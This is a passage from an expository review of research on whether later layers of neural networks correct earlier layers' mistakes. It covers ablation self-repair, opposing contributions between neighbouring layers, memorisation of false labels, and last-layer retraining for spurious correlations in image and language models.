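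One of their experiments doesn't depend on the lens. They took activations from a question whose answer is "positive" or "negative" and inserted them at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the insertion was in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the insertion was in the later layers. This suggests that the range of possible answers was fixed only in the later layers, at about the depth the lens had indicated.

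Function words such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. This matches the finding for images, where easy cases settle early. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, seem to contradict this pattern. They found no sign that harder mathematics problems, or questions that need more steps of reasoning, make a model rely more on its later layers.

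The two studies measure different things, though. Gupta and colleagues recorded when the final token first becomes readable, while Csordás and colleagues measured how much skipping layers disturbed the processing of later tokens. A model can use the same layers for every problem even if some tokens become readable sooner than others. Csordás and colleagues also used only 20 examples at each level of difficulty, and small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

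Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, where the logit lens predictions begin to match the final output around the middle layer. After that, skipping a layer hardly affects later tokens, although it still affects the current one. They conclude that the second half of the model mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and doesn't build new intermediate results. Such adjustments, like the small later changes in residual image networks, could correct only mistakes made by a narrow margin.

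The most direct count of fixes and breaks comes from Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion model starts with every position in a text blank and fills in the blanks over many steps, running the whole network at each step. Zhong and colleagues applied the final classifier to every layer of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model of this kind, while it solved ten school mathematics problems in 64 steps each. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they calculated the number of fixes per position and the number of breaks per position. In the later layers, fixes increased more than breaks did. On this evidence, the layers do more than reshuffle the guesses, which is all network B does in the invented example.

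But a guess counts as "right" here if it matches the text the model eventually produced. The model solved only seven of the ten problems, so in the other three a change towards its own wrong answer counts as a fix. The last layer's guesses also determine what the model writes, so agreement with the finished text has to increase towards the end. And because Zhong and colleagues used the final classifier without any translation, some fixes may occur when the activations take a form this classifier can use, with no change in what they encode.

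### What carries over to images

Language models and vision transformers share the same basic design, so the method of counting fixes and breaks at every layer works for both, but the results aren't directly comparable. A text can usually continue in several acceptable ways, so the language studies compare each layer's guess with the model's own output. Kaya and colleagues instead compared guesses with the labels of test photographs. Their ratio of twelve fixes to each break therefore measures correctness, while the rates for the diffusion model measure consistency with its own output.

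The common-word guess has no counterpart in most image experiments either. Every class in CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet has the same number of training photographs, so a readout without information has no more common class to guess. In a network trained on 950 short-haired cats and 50 long-haired ones, early readouts might similarly favour whatever is common in training. Neither Kaya and colleagues nor Baldock and colleagues counted fixes for each subgroup, so their results don't show whether this happens.

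The patch experiments used images, but the layers that corrected the errors belong to a language model that was trained on text before it was adapted to images. An ordinary image classifier may or may not do the same. The evidence for classifiers comes from convolutional networks, where readouts change from wrong to right much more often than the reverse, at least between an early layer and the output.

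Correction would produce that pattern, but so would new evidence arriving in later layers. In the toy classifier with hair and ears, the readout after the later block would change from wrong to right for every long-haired cat and from right to wrong for every short-haired cat with folded ears, even though that block does not use the early score.

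## Altering one layer and measuring the response of later ones

A researcher can test whether a later layer corrects an earlier one or adds evidence that it would have added anyway. The test is to change the earlier layer's contribution, run the rest of the network, and measure whether the later layer's contribution changes.

The toy classifier of cats and dogs fails this test. If an experimenter lowers the early score of a long-haired cat from −1 to −5, the later block still adds 2, and the total of −3 means "dog". A second version of the later block could also use the early score, r, and compute 4e − 2 − r. For a cat with pointed ears, it adds 3 when r is −1 and 7 when r is −5, so the total is 2 both times. Only the second block responds to the size of the earlier error. Readouts on the unaltered photograph would not show this difference, because they would change from "dog" to "cat" with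 either block.

### Later layers that compensate for a missing one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ran such an experiment on Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. As in a vision transformer, each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The final classifier turns the running total of their outputs into a score for every possible next token. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

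The researchers measured the importance of each part in two ways. The direct effect is how much the part's output adds to the score of the model's preferred token, which they calculated by applying the final classifier to that output alone. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the part and let all later layers respond. They ablated a part by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt.

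For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the part's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 raised the preferred token's score more than usual, while most other attention parts hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, the later changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

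Part of that 70 per cent came instead from several late MLPs, which lower the preferred token's score in the intact model and lowered it by less after the ablation. Suppose that an attention part adds 1 to a score and a later MLP always subtracts 70 per cent of that amount. The net contribution is 0.3, so ablating the attention part lowers the score by only 0.3 instead of 1. By the measure above, the model has repaired 70 per cent of the damage, although the MLP just has less to subtract and no later part has replaced the missing contribution.

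The mixture changed with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92 per cent of the variation in how later layers changed, but almost all of that compensation came from MLPs subtracting less. The subtraction happens even without ablation and depends on what an earlier layer contributed, but it is a poor example of correction. McGrath and colleagues used facts that the model could complete correctly, so the MLPs were mostly lowering the score of the right answer.

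### Repair of single attention heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead, in several families of model and on ordinary text of the kind used in training. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

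Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Later changes sometimes restored far less than the removed head had contributed and sometimes more, in which case the model predicted the next token better without the head. One would expect less variation if later layers were responding to a clearly detected fault.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although that model has no attention part or MLP after them. The cause is arithmetic. Before the final classifier, the model divides its activations by a number S that is proportional to their overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the score changes by

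(S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose score is 10, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The self-repair is therefore 0.19, even though no later unit's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They offer this as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

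Some of the remaining compensation came from a few neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. These neurons often worked like the MLPs in Chinchilla, which lowered the score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

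Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which is the language-model counterpart of the refinement that Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed for image networks. Several heads in successive layers may be able to perform the same task, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. The first head normally performs it and leaves a signal that it is done, so the others contribute little. If an experimenter ablates the first head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task.

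To look for such signals, they added a head's output back into its own input. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as the hypothesis predicts, but others contributed more. Heads that perform some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, didn't seem to have substitutes. The hypothesis may therefore be true of only some tasks.

### Why repair after ablation is weak evidence

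A later head passes the test that the toy classifier failed if it contributes only when an earlier head hasn't. But this behavior doesn't show that later layers correct the mistakes earlier layers make on ordinary inputs.

A network that recovers when a layer is ablated may not correct that layer's mistakes, because ablation removes the layer's useful output or substitutes output from a different prompt, while a mistake passes on misleading information about the current prompt. Suppose a network has a main ear detector and a backup that is active only when the main one is inactive. Ablating the main detector would activate the backup, and the network would still recognise the cat. But if the main detector responds to a pointed paper hat, the backup stays inactive and the mistake is not corrected. If the main detector misses a folded ear, the backup may miss it too, since it learned from the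 same photographs.

Ablation can also produce combinations of activations that no real input would cause. McGrath and colleagues point out that such damage never occurs when the model is in use, so a capacity to repair it seems a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks with substitute components. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful function, but they warn that much of it may be a by-product of other mechanisms, as the rescaling is.

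Self-repair, like duplicate units, could explain why removing an important component may do little harm in ablation experiments, including those on vision models.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for correction in models that nobody had damaged. They took each layer's contribution, the increment c_i that it adds to the activations, and compared it with the next layer's by cosine similarity,

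cos(c_i, c_(i+1)) = (c_i · c_(i+1)) / (‖c_i‖ ‖c_(i+1)‖)

where ‖c‖ is the length of a vector and −1 again means opposite directions. If each layer simply added new information or reinforced what was there, the values should be zero or positive.

The similarity between neighbouring layers was negative in five of seven families of open language models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). Over about 100,000 tokens, it averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, showed no consistent opposition between neighbours.

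If two contributions have equal length and a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first, and this cancelling accounts for only 4 per cent of the second's squared length (0.2²). At −0.4, it cancels two fifths, and the share is 16 per cent. Most of what each layer adds therefore does not reverse the previous layer's contribution.

The opposition is much too strong to be chance, however, since random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B have similarities of only about 0.016 in size. Real contributions vary less than random directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired one layer's contribution for one token with the next layer's contribution for a different token. These similarities averaged about −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. If the two layers merely tended to point in opposite directions regardless of the token, these mismatched pairs would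 have shown opposition too. The second layer's contribution must therefore depend on the particular token, as it would if it were reversing something specific.

The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training, visible in the middle layers after 21 per cent, and stronger and more widespread by the end. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in a similar way. Within layers, the MLPs seem to produce most of the reversal, since their outputs oppose those of both the preceding attention part and the preceding MLP, whereas the outputs of attention parts tend to agree with one another.

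Opposition was also more frequent for some tokens than others. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted the pairs of neighbouring layers with a similarity below −0.1. A line break had 12.4 such pairs on average, and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, which the researchers suggest is because the meaning of such tokens depends more on context. In support, they found that the count per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

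The list of tokens is weaker support than it looks. "Jul" and "Today" are near the top, but each occurs exactly 100 times in 100 documents. They presumably come from a date line that opens every document, so their scores reflect one repeated context rather than dates in general.

### Changing the strength of a contribution

Opposition alone doesn't show that one layer responds to the other, because both could be responding to something earlier. To distinguish these cases, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied layer i's contribution by 1 + α before passing it on, with α between −1 (removed) and 1 (doubled), and measured how strongly the next layer opposed the original contribution.

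The opposition grew roughly in proportion to α, but began to weaken beyond about three times the original strength. Removing the contribution made the similarity positive, most clearly in early layers, which means that the next layer partly supplied what was missing. This resembles the Hydra effect, and the same caution applies. Between these extremes, the smooth change is good evidence that the next layer's output depends directly on what the previous layer contributed.

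A simple rule could produce much of this result. Suppose that the next layer adds new content n, perpendicular to the previous contribution c and equally long, and always subtracts a fifth of c. The similarity is then about −0.20, and doubling c changes it to −0.37. Such a layer responds to its predecessor, but it subtracts the same fraction of everything, so it would reduce good evidence for "cat" as readily as bad evidence for "dog".

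To find out whether the subtraction is selective, Patrawala and colleagues computed the layer's Jacobian J, the matrix that gives the change in its output for any small change Δ in its input:

(new contribution) ≈ (old contribution) + JΔ

They then split the input space into perpendicular directions, each with a number λ (an eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J) that gives the layer's response along that direction. If the previous layer adds an extra amount z along one of these directions, it becomes about (1 + λ)z after the next layer. The extra amount disappears at λ = −1, stays the same at λ = 0, and grows by half at λ = 0.5.

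For 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other, the researchers examined the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's contribution was largest. The values of λ formed two groups, one near −1 and one near 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, the values formed a single group near 0. So when layers oppose each other, the later one almost completely removes some parts of the earlier one's contribution and strengthens others, which the simple rule above can't explain. But the 50 directions account for only about 15 per cent of the variance in the earlier contribution, so they don't describe what happens to most of it.

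### Whether the removed content was wrong

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose and reject". One layer adds several candidate features, and the next uses the context to remove those that don't fit. Their example is the token "202" in "1,808,202". One layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would use the surrounding digits to remove the wrong ones.

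If this is right, it is very close to the cat story, because a later layer removes a wrong intermediate result during normal operation. But the example is hypothetical, and Patrawala and colleagues state that they did not test the hypothesis. Their measurements show that the next layer removes something, but not what it removes or whether it was false.

At least three other accounts would also produce opposing contributions:

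- The removed content may have been true and no longer needed. A layer could use an ear feature to compute a head feature and then clear the ear feature to make room. Patrawala and colleagues mention this possibility, but find it odd that the clearing comes so soon, when only one layer has had the chance to use the information.
- The next layer may move information instead of deleting it. If one layer adds (1, 0) and the next adds (−1, 1), the sum is (0, 1). The similarity is −0.71, yet the amount that was in the first coordinate is now in the second. The values of λ wouldn't reveal this, because each describes the response along one direction only.
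- Layers may overshoot. Most of these models rescale the activations before each attention part and MLP, which therefore can't detect how large the running total is. A layer might add too much and the next trim the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since the removal is selective and also occurs in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which rescale differently.

Trimming an excess would be a correction of a kind, but of the strength of a contribution and not of a mistaken answer.

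GPT-2 and Phi are exceptions. They predict text without this pattern, so it isn't necessary for a language model to work. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, may have prevented it. That is plausible, because the next layer can't reliably cancel an excess if dropout sometimes switches off the part that cancels it. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

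Testing "propose and reject" itself would require text whose correct interpretation is known. For numbers such as 1,808,202, a researcher could find the directions for "thousand" and "million" and measure how much of each the next layer removes. If the hypothesis is right, that layer should remove wrong candidates much more often than right ones. Blocking the removal should make the model's predictions worse, with errors that match the wrong candidate left in place.

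### Vision transformers

The cat example concerns images, but Patrawala and colleagues studied only language models. They contrast their findings with one result for vision transformers, from *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024). They describe that result as positive similarity between the contributions of layers, but the study did not measure this.

Jiang and colleagues compared the activations after each layer, which are running totals, rather than what each layer adds. In a small vision transformer with 12 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average similarity between layers was almost never negative and was higher for layers closer together. They found the same trend in CLIP.

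Activations after two successive layers can be very similar even when the second layer cancels everything the first one added. Suppose the activations are (10, 0), one layer adds (0, 1) and the next adds (0, −1). The two additions have a cosine similarity of −1, but the activations after each layer, (10, 1) and (10, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Jiang and colleagues attribute the similarity between layers largely to residual connections, which carry most of the old activations forward.

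Their theoretical argument addresses increments only by assumption. To explain why similarity rises steadily, they assume that training makes the activations move in equal steps along a straight line from the first layer to the last. Every layer would then add the same vector, so neighbouring contributions would have a similarity of 1. They acknowledge that real networks may not follow this line exactly. Their results therefore don't establish whether neighbouring layers of a vision transformer reinforce or counteract each other. This would be easy to measure by subtracting the activations before each layer from those after it.

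### Features that last for one layer

If a layer removes part of what the previous layer added, a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds at one layer may be largely gone at the next. An autoencoder trained on a single layer can't distinguish lasting features from temporary ones. For example, an ear feature might be active at layer 6 because of a pointed leaf and vanish at layer 7. Someone who looked only at layer 6 would conclude that the network had mistaken the leaf for an ear, although the mistake never reached the output.

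Patrawala and colleagues think this could explain some difficulties with dictionary features. They cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found that a language model judged more than half of the active features in a text to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to it. Templeton and colleagues also had to raise some features to as much as ten times their highest normal value to change a model's behaviour, perhaps because later layers counteract smaller changes. However, poor labels would also make features look irrelevant, and a feature may need a large increase because it has little influence on the output.

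A researcher can check how long a feature lasts by increasing it slightly at one layer and measuring how much of the increase remains after the next. A feature that disappears may still matter, because the next layer can use it before removing it. If an ear feature lasts for only one layer, suppressing it there could change the network's answer. Suppressing the same direction two layers later would have no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not use ears.

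## Where overfitting to subgroups arises and where it is undone

The language-model experiments tested whether later layers respond to earlier ones, but not whether later layers repair failures on a subgroup. To test this for cats, a researcher could train a classifier on some breeds, test it on others, and compare how well each layer separates the unfamiliar cats from other animals. Researchers have run tests much like this, but most of their comparisons between layers involve retraining part of the network, which differs from a later layer changing an earlier layer's prediction.

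### The cats in Living-17

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built tests of this kind from ImageNet, which has separate classes for many breeds and species. They merged similar classes into broader ones, such as "domestic cat" and "bear", and trained networks to output only the broad label. For each broad class, they used half of the original classes for training and the other half for testing. The network therefore has to apply the label "domestic cat" to kinds of cat that were not in its training set.

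One of these tests, Living-17, has 17 broad classes with four kinds of animal in each. For domestic cats, the network trains on tiger cats and Egyptian cats, and the test uses Persian and Siamese cats. This is close to the cat example, but it doesn't test hair length alone, because Siamese cats are short-haired like the training cats. A network might fail on them because of their pale coats and dark faces.

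The table shows accuracy over all 17 classes, where random guessing would give about 6%. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer on photographs of the new kinds.

| Network | New photographs of familiar kinds | New kinds | New kinds, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 58.2 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| ResNet-18, trained on altered textures | 79.2 | 44.0 | 72.7 |

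The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 34 points on the new kinds. These kinds weren't simply harder to recognise, since Santurkar and colleagues divided the kinds at random, and networks trained on the new kinds from the start did better than the retrained ones. In a version with two classes at a time, people were about as accurate on new kinds as on familiar ones, with any difference within the margin of error. The best network did better than people on familiar kinds but worse on new ones. The drop in accuracy varied widely between classes, so it may have been larger or smaller than average for cats.

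Although the network trained on altered textures relies less on fur texture, it coped worse with unfamiliar breeds than the ordinary ResNet-18, keeping 56 per cent of its accuracy compared with 63 per cent. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks.

Retraining the last layer fits a new readout to the same activations, which tests whether errors come from a layer or from its readout. In the ResNet-50, it restored 28 of the 34 lost points. Most of the information needed to classify the new kinds was therefore already in the last hidden layer, although the network had never trained on them. The figure is slightly too high because Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate from 13 candidates by accuracy on the test photographs. It also covers only the new kinds, so the retrained layer may have become more accurate on Persians but less accurate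 on tiger cats.

They also varied how different the two halves of each class were. When the new kinds were less closely related to the familiar ones, accuracy on them fell much further. But after retraining, accuracy was similar regardless of how they had divided the kinds. The division therefore mainly affected how the last layer used the features and had much less effect on whether the features could separate the new kinds.

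### Absent, rare and misleadingly photographed cats

Long-haired cats may be absent from the training set, as Persians are in Living-17. The training loss then doesn't depend on them, so nothing in training favours a unit or layer that would recognise them.

They may instead be rare, so that errors on them hardly affect the loss. The average accuracy also conceals these errors, as it did for the classifier that recognised all the short-haired cats but only half of the long-haired ones. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) defines as the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst:

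worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / photographs in g)

For that classifier, it is 50 per cent, while overall accuracy on cats is 97.5 per cent. The measure requires enough test photographs in each subgroup. Living-17 has 1,700 test photographs, or 100 per broad class, so accuracy for a single breed of cat would be based on about 50 of them.

Finally, a misleading cue may accompany the common subgroup. Suppose that nearly all the cats in the training set are on sofas and nearly all the dogs are on grass. A network that relies on the background will misclassify a cat on grass, even if the cat looks like the cats in the training set. More photographs of cats on sofas wouldn't help, but a few of cats on grass and dogs on sofas might.

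The usual test of whether a model relies on misleading cues is Waterbirds, a set of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in all but 240 of 4,795 pictures. Another common test, CelebA, uses portraits of celebrities. The task is to recognise hair colour, but this is correlated with gender in the training set, where blond men are a small minority.

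### When fitting a rare example helps

Fitting a rare subgroup closely isn't always a mistake. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) summarise a theory from Feldman (2020) and Feldman and Zhang (2020) that a network may have to memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy on new data. The theory applies to long-tailed data, which contain many kinds of example that each occur very rarely.

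Memorisation has a specific meaning here. It compares networks trained with and without a given photograph:

memorisation of photograph i = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i)

An ordinary tabby might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the network can learn its class from the other tabbies. The only hairless cat in the training set might score 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

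Suppose a fifth of all cats belong to rare kinds and each kind appears once in the training set. A network that recognises every ordinary cat but no rare ones is right 80 per cent of the time. If memorising the single examples lets it recognise half of the new cats of those kinds, its accuracy rises to 90 per cent. Memorising a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" brings no such benefit, but with only one example of each, the network may be unable to tell a rare cat from a mislabelled photograph.

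A unit that responds to one unusual cat is not necessarily a sign of overfitting. To find out, a researcher would have to test whether the unit helps the network recognize new cats of the same kind.

### Where networks memorise

The cat example assumes that an early layer overfits and a later one compensates. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues found nearly the reverse for memorised labels in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021). They gave some of the training photographs random labels and trained networks until they fitted nearly all of them, in some cases for 1,000 passes through the data. Their main example is a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

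At each layer, they measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes. Their measure, called manifold capacity, is

capacity = P / N

where P is the largest number of classes that can usually be divided into any two groups by a flat boundary, and N is the number of dimensions. If the limit is 100 classes in 500 dimensions, the capacity is 0.2. They calculated it twice for the mislabelled photographs. A cat with the training label "dog" counted as a dog in one calculation and as a cat in the other.

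Partway through training, when the network did best on new photographs, the true classes of the mislabelled photographs were easier to separate in deeper layers. The network was grouping many of the cats labelled "dog" with other cats. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed and still provided this useful grouping, but the last few layers had undone it. In those layers, the false classes had become much easier to separate and the true classes harder.

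Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the memorising starts late in training. Each example pushes the weights in a direction that depends on its label and on how its activations differ from the average. The pushes from correctly labelled cats add up because cats share features, while those from photographs labelled "dog" by chance mostly cancel because the photographs have little in common. This is some reason to expect rare breeds to behave differently from random labels, since ten Persians share features with one another and probably with other cats.

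To check where the overfitting arose, they took the fully trained VGG-16 and reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. When they reset only the last convolutional layer, the network's accuracy on new photographs was more than 90 per cent of the peak it had reached partway through training.

Maini and colleagues, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, dispute that memorisation happens in the last layers. They mislabelled 10 per cent of the images in three datasets of small images and trained two residual networks and a vision transformer on them. They then rewound one layer at a time and measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images instead of on new ones. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on this accuracy, and the layers that mattered most differed between networks.

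In a further experiment, they reset one layer of a 9-layer residual network to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled photographs, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network again gave the false labels for nearly all the mislabelled photographs, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels. The result doesn't rule out memorisation in the later layers as a group, because if several late layers each hold enough information, resetting any one of them will make no difference.

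Maini and colleagues then looked for the units responsible. For each photograph, they repeatedly switched off the most important remaining filter or weight until the network's answer changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled photographs and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The important units were spread across several layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of photograph.

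Stephenson and colleagues measured where the false classes become easy to separate, while Maini and colleagues measured which weights the network needs to produce the false labels. An early unit might respond to an odd detail of one mislabelled cat, such as a red collar, and a late layer might turn that response into "dog". The false label would then be readable only in the late layer, although the network also needed the early unit. Baldock and colleagues placed mislabelled images in the later layers using prediction depth, which also records only where an answer becomes readable. The first two studies also differed in their networks, share of false labels and length of training, so they may conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

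Two other studies found that some useful information survives when a network memorises false labels. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained a network with six hidden layers on handwritten digits with varying shares of false labels. Readouts from the first layer estimated simple properties, such as a digit's area, equally well whatever the share of false labels, but false labels reduced accuracy more in deeper layers. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one can recover much of the information about the true labels from the layers' outputs without changing any weights, even in networks that have memorised false labels.

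A Persian cat labelled "cat" is an unusual example with a true label, so experiments with false labels only approximate this case. Maini and colleagues came closer to it by repeating their experiments without false labels, using photographs that networks tend to misclassify unless trained on them. When they reset any single layer and retrained it only on typical photographs, the network still classified all the unusual ones correctly. If networks overfit to rare cats in the same way, no single layer is responsible.

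They also designed a training method that confines memorisation to chosen units. Some units are always active, and each training photograph has a few others that are active only when the network trains on that photograph. Switching off these photograph-specific units after training on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on the mislabelled photographs from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised accuracy on new photographs from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy on the other training photographs fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent. Most of those newly misclassified were already wrongly labelled in CIFAR-10, ambiguous, or unusual. Removing memorised examples helped overall because so many labels were false, but it also reduced accuracy on unusual photographs, as Feldman and Zhang's theory predicts.

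### Misleading backgrounds and the last layer

The evidence about which part of the network causes errors is better for misleading cues. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of the training pictures. They then tested the networks on birds with backgrounds and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

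| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that had never seen a mismatched background did very badly on such pictures. Yet with the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on grey backgrounds. It had learned good bird features but gave the background too much weight.

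Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and a duck adds 2 while a forest background subtracts 3. The sum is −1, so the network classifies the duck as a landbird. If later layers discounted the background whenever it conflicted with the bird, the score for the whole picture would be higher than this sum. The approximate additivity therefore suggests that the network does little of this correction. In this respect it resembles the toy cat classifier, whose later block added the same evidence from the ears whether the early score was right or wrong.

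Kirichenko and colleagues propose retraining only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. In the example, this could reduce the forest's contribution from −3 to nearly zero, so that the duck's contribution of 2 would decide the answer. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), this method raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9 to 92.6 per cent and lowered it only slightly for birds on matching backgrounds.

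The same study tested the method on photographs of skin lesions in which a patch on the skin was a misleading cue. Accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy for benign lesions without a patch fell considerably, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The study also questions whether the retrained network has stopped using all the misleading features.

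The ResNet-50s had trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so they may have learned their bird features from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch to check whether networks can learn the right features despite a misleading cue. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed, for example, a coat or a dress. The bottom half determined the label, but in the strictest version the digit also matched the label in every training image.

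These networks relied entirely on the digit and got every mismatched picture wrong. Even so, a readout fitted to the last convolutional layer on balanced pictures could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. The main exception was a version with cars and trucks in the bottom half, which are much harder to tell apart than digits. When 1 or 5 per cent of the training pictures broke the rule, the network learned features that let readouts work well for cars and trucks too, though it largely ignored those features in its own predictions.

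These results, like those on Living-17, are hard to reconcile with the idea that the overfitting arises in a narrow early detector. The network had useful features before its last layer, and the last layer combined them badly. Retraining that layer corrected the mistake, but only because researchers provided new labelled pictures.

### Retraining other layers

Retraining the last layer isn't always the best repair. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of a network at a time on a small set of labelled pictures from the new conditions and kept the rest frozen. If the network is f_3(f_2(f_1(x))), retraining the first block changes only f_1.

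The best block to retrain depended on what had changed in the data. For blurred or noisy images, it was the first block, and retraining it alone beat retraining the whole network by almost 3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For new kinds of animal in Living-17, it was a middle block. For Waterbirds and CelebA, it was the last layer, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues.

Two larger tests on a CLIP vision transformer followed the same pattern. Camelyon17 contains medical images from different hospitals, where the lighting varies. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use from different regions and years. The table shows the percentage accuracy under the new conditions.

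| Part retrained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| Everything | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three layers | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three layers | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer only | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Of the two, FMoW is more like the cat example, because buildings of the same type look different in different regions, as cats do in different breeds. Retraining the last layer helped little on average, while retraining the last three raised accuracy by over 9 points. This suggests that the features needed adjusting, as well as the way the last layer combined them. However, the last-layer results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

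Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to relations that stay the same. Blurring a photograph of a cat, for example, doesn't change the relation between ears, heads and cats, so later layers can stay as they are if the first block learns to deal with the blur. Retraining every layer on a few pictures risks spoiling those that were already suitable. The advantage of retraining only the first block would shrink or disappear with plenty of new data.

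The best place to repair a fault may not be where it arose. If an early unit outputs half the activation it should, doubling the weights applied to its output corrects the answer just as well as fixing the unit would. The experiment shows which block is most useful to change when data is limited, but the overfitting may have occurred in a different block.

The middle block's advantage on Living-17 may partly reflect features left over from training on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues started from a network already trained on that dataset, where Persian and Siamese cats have their own classes. The network had therefore learned to recognise both breeds before they trained it on "domestic cat" images that included neither.

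### Better answers from earlier layers

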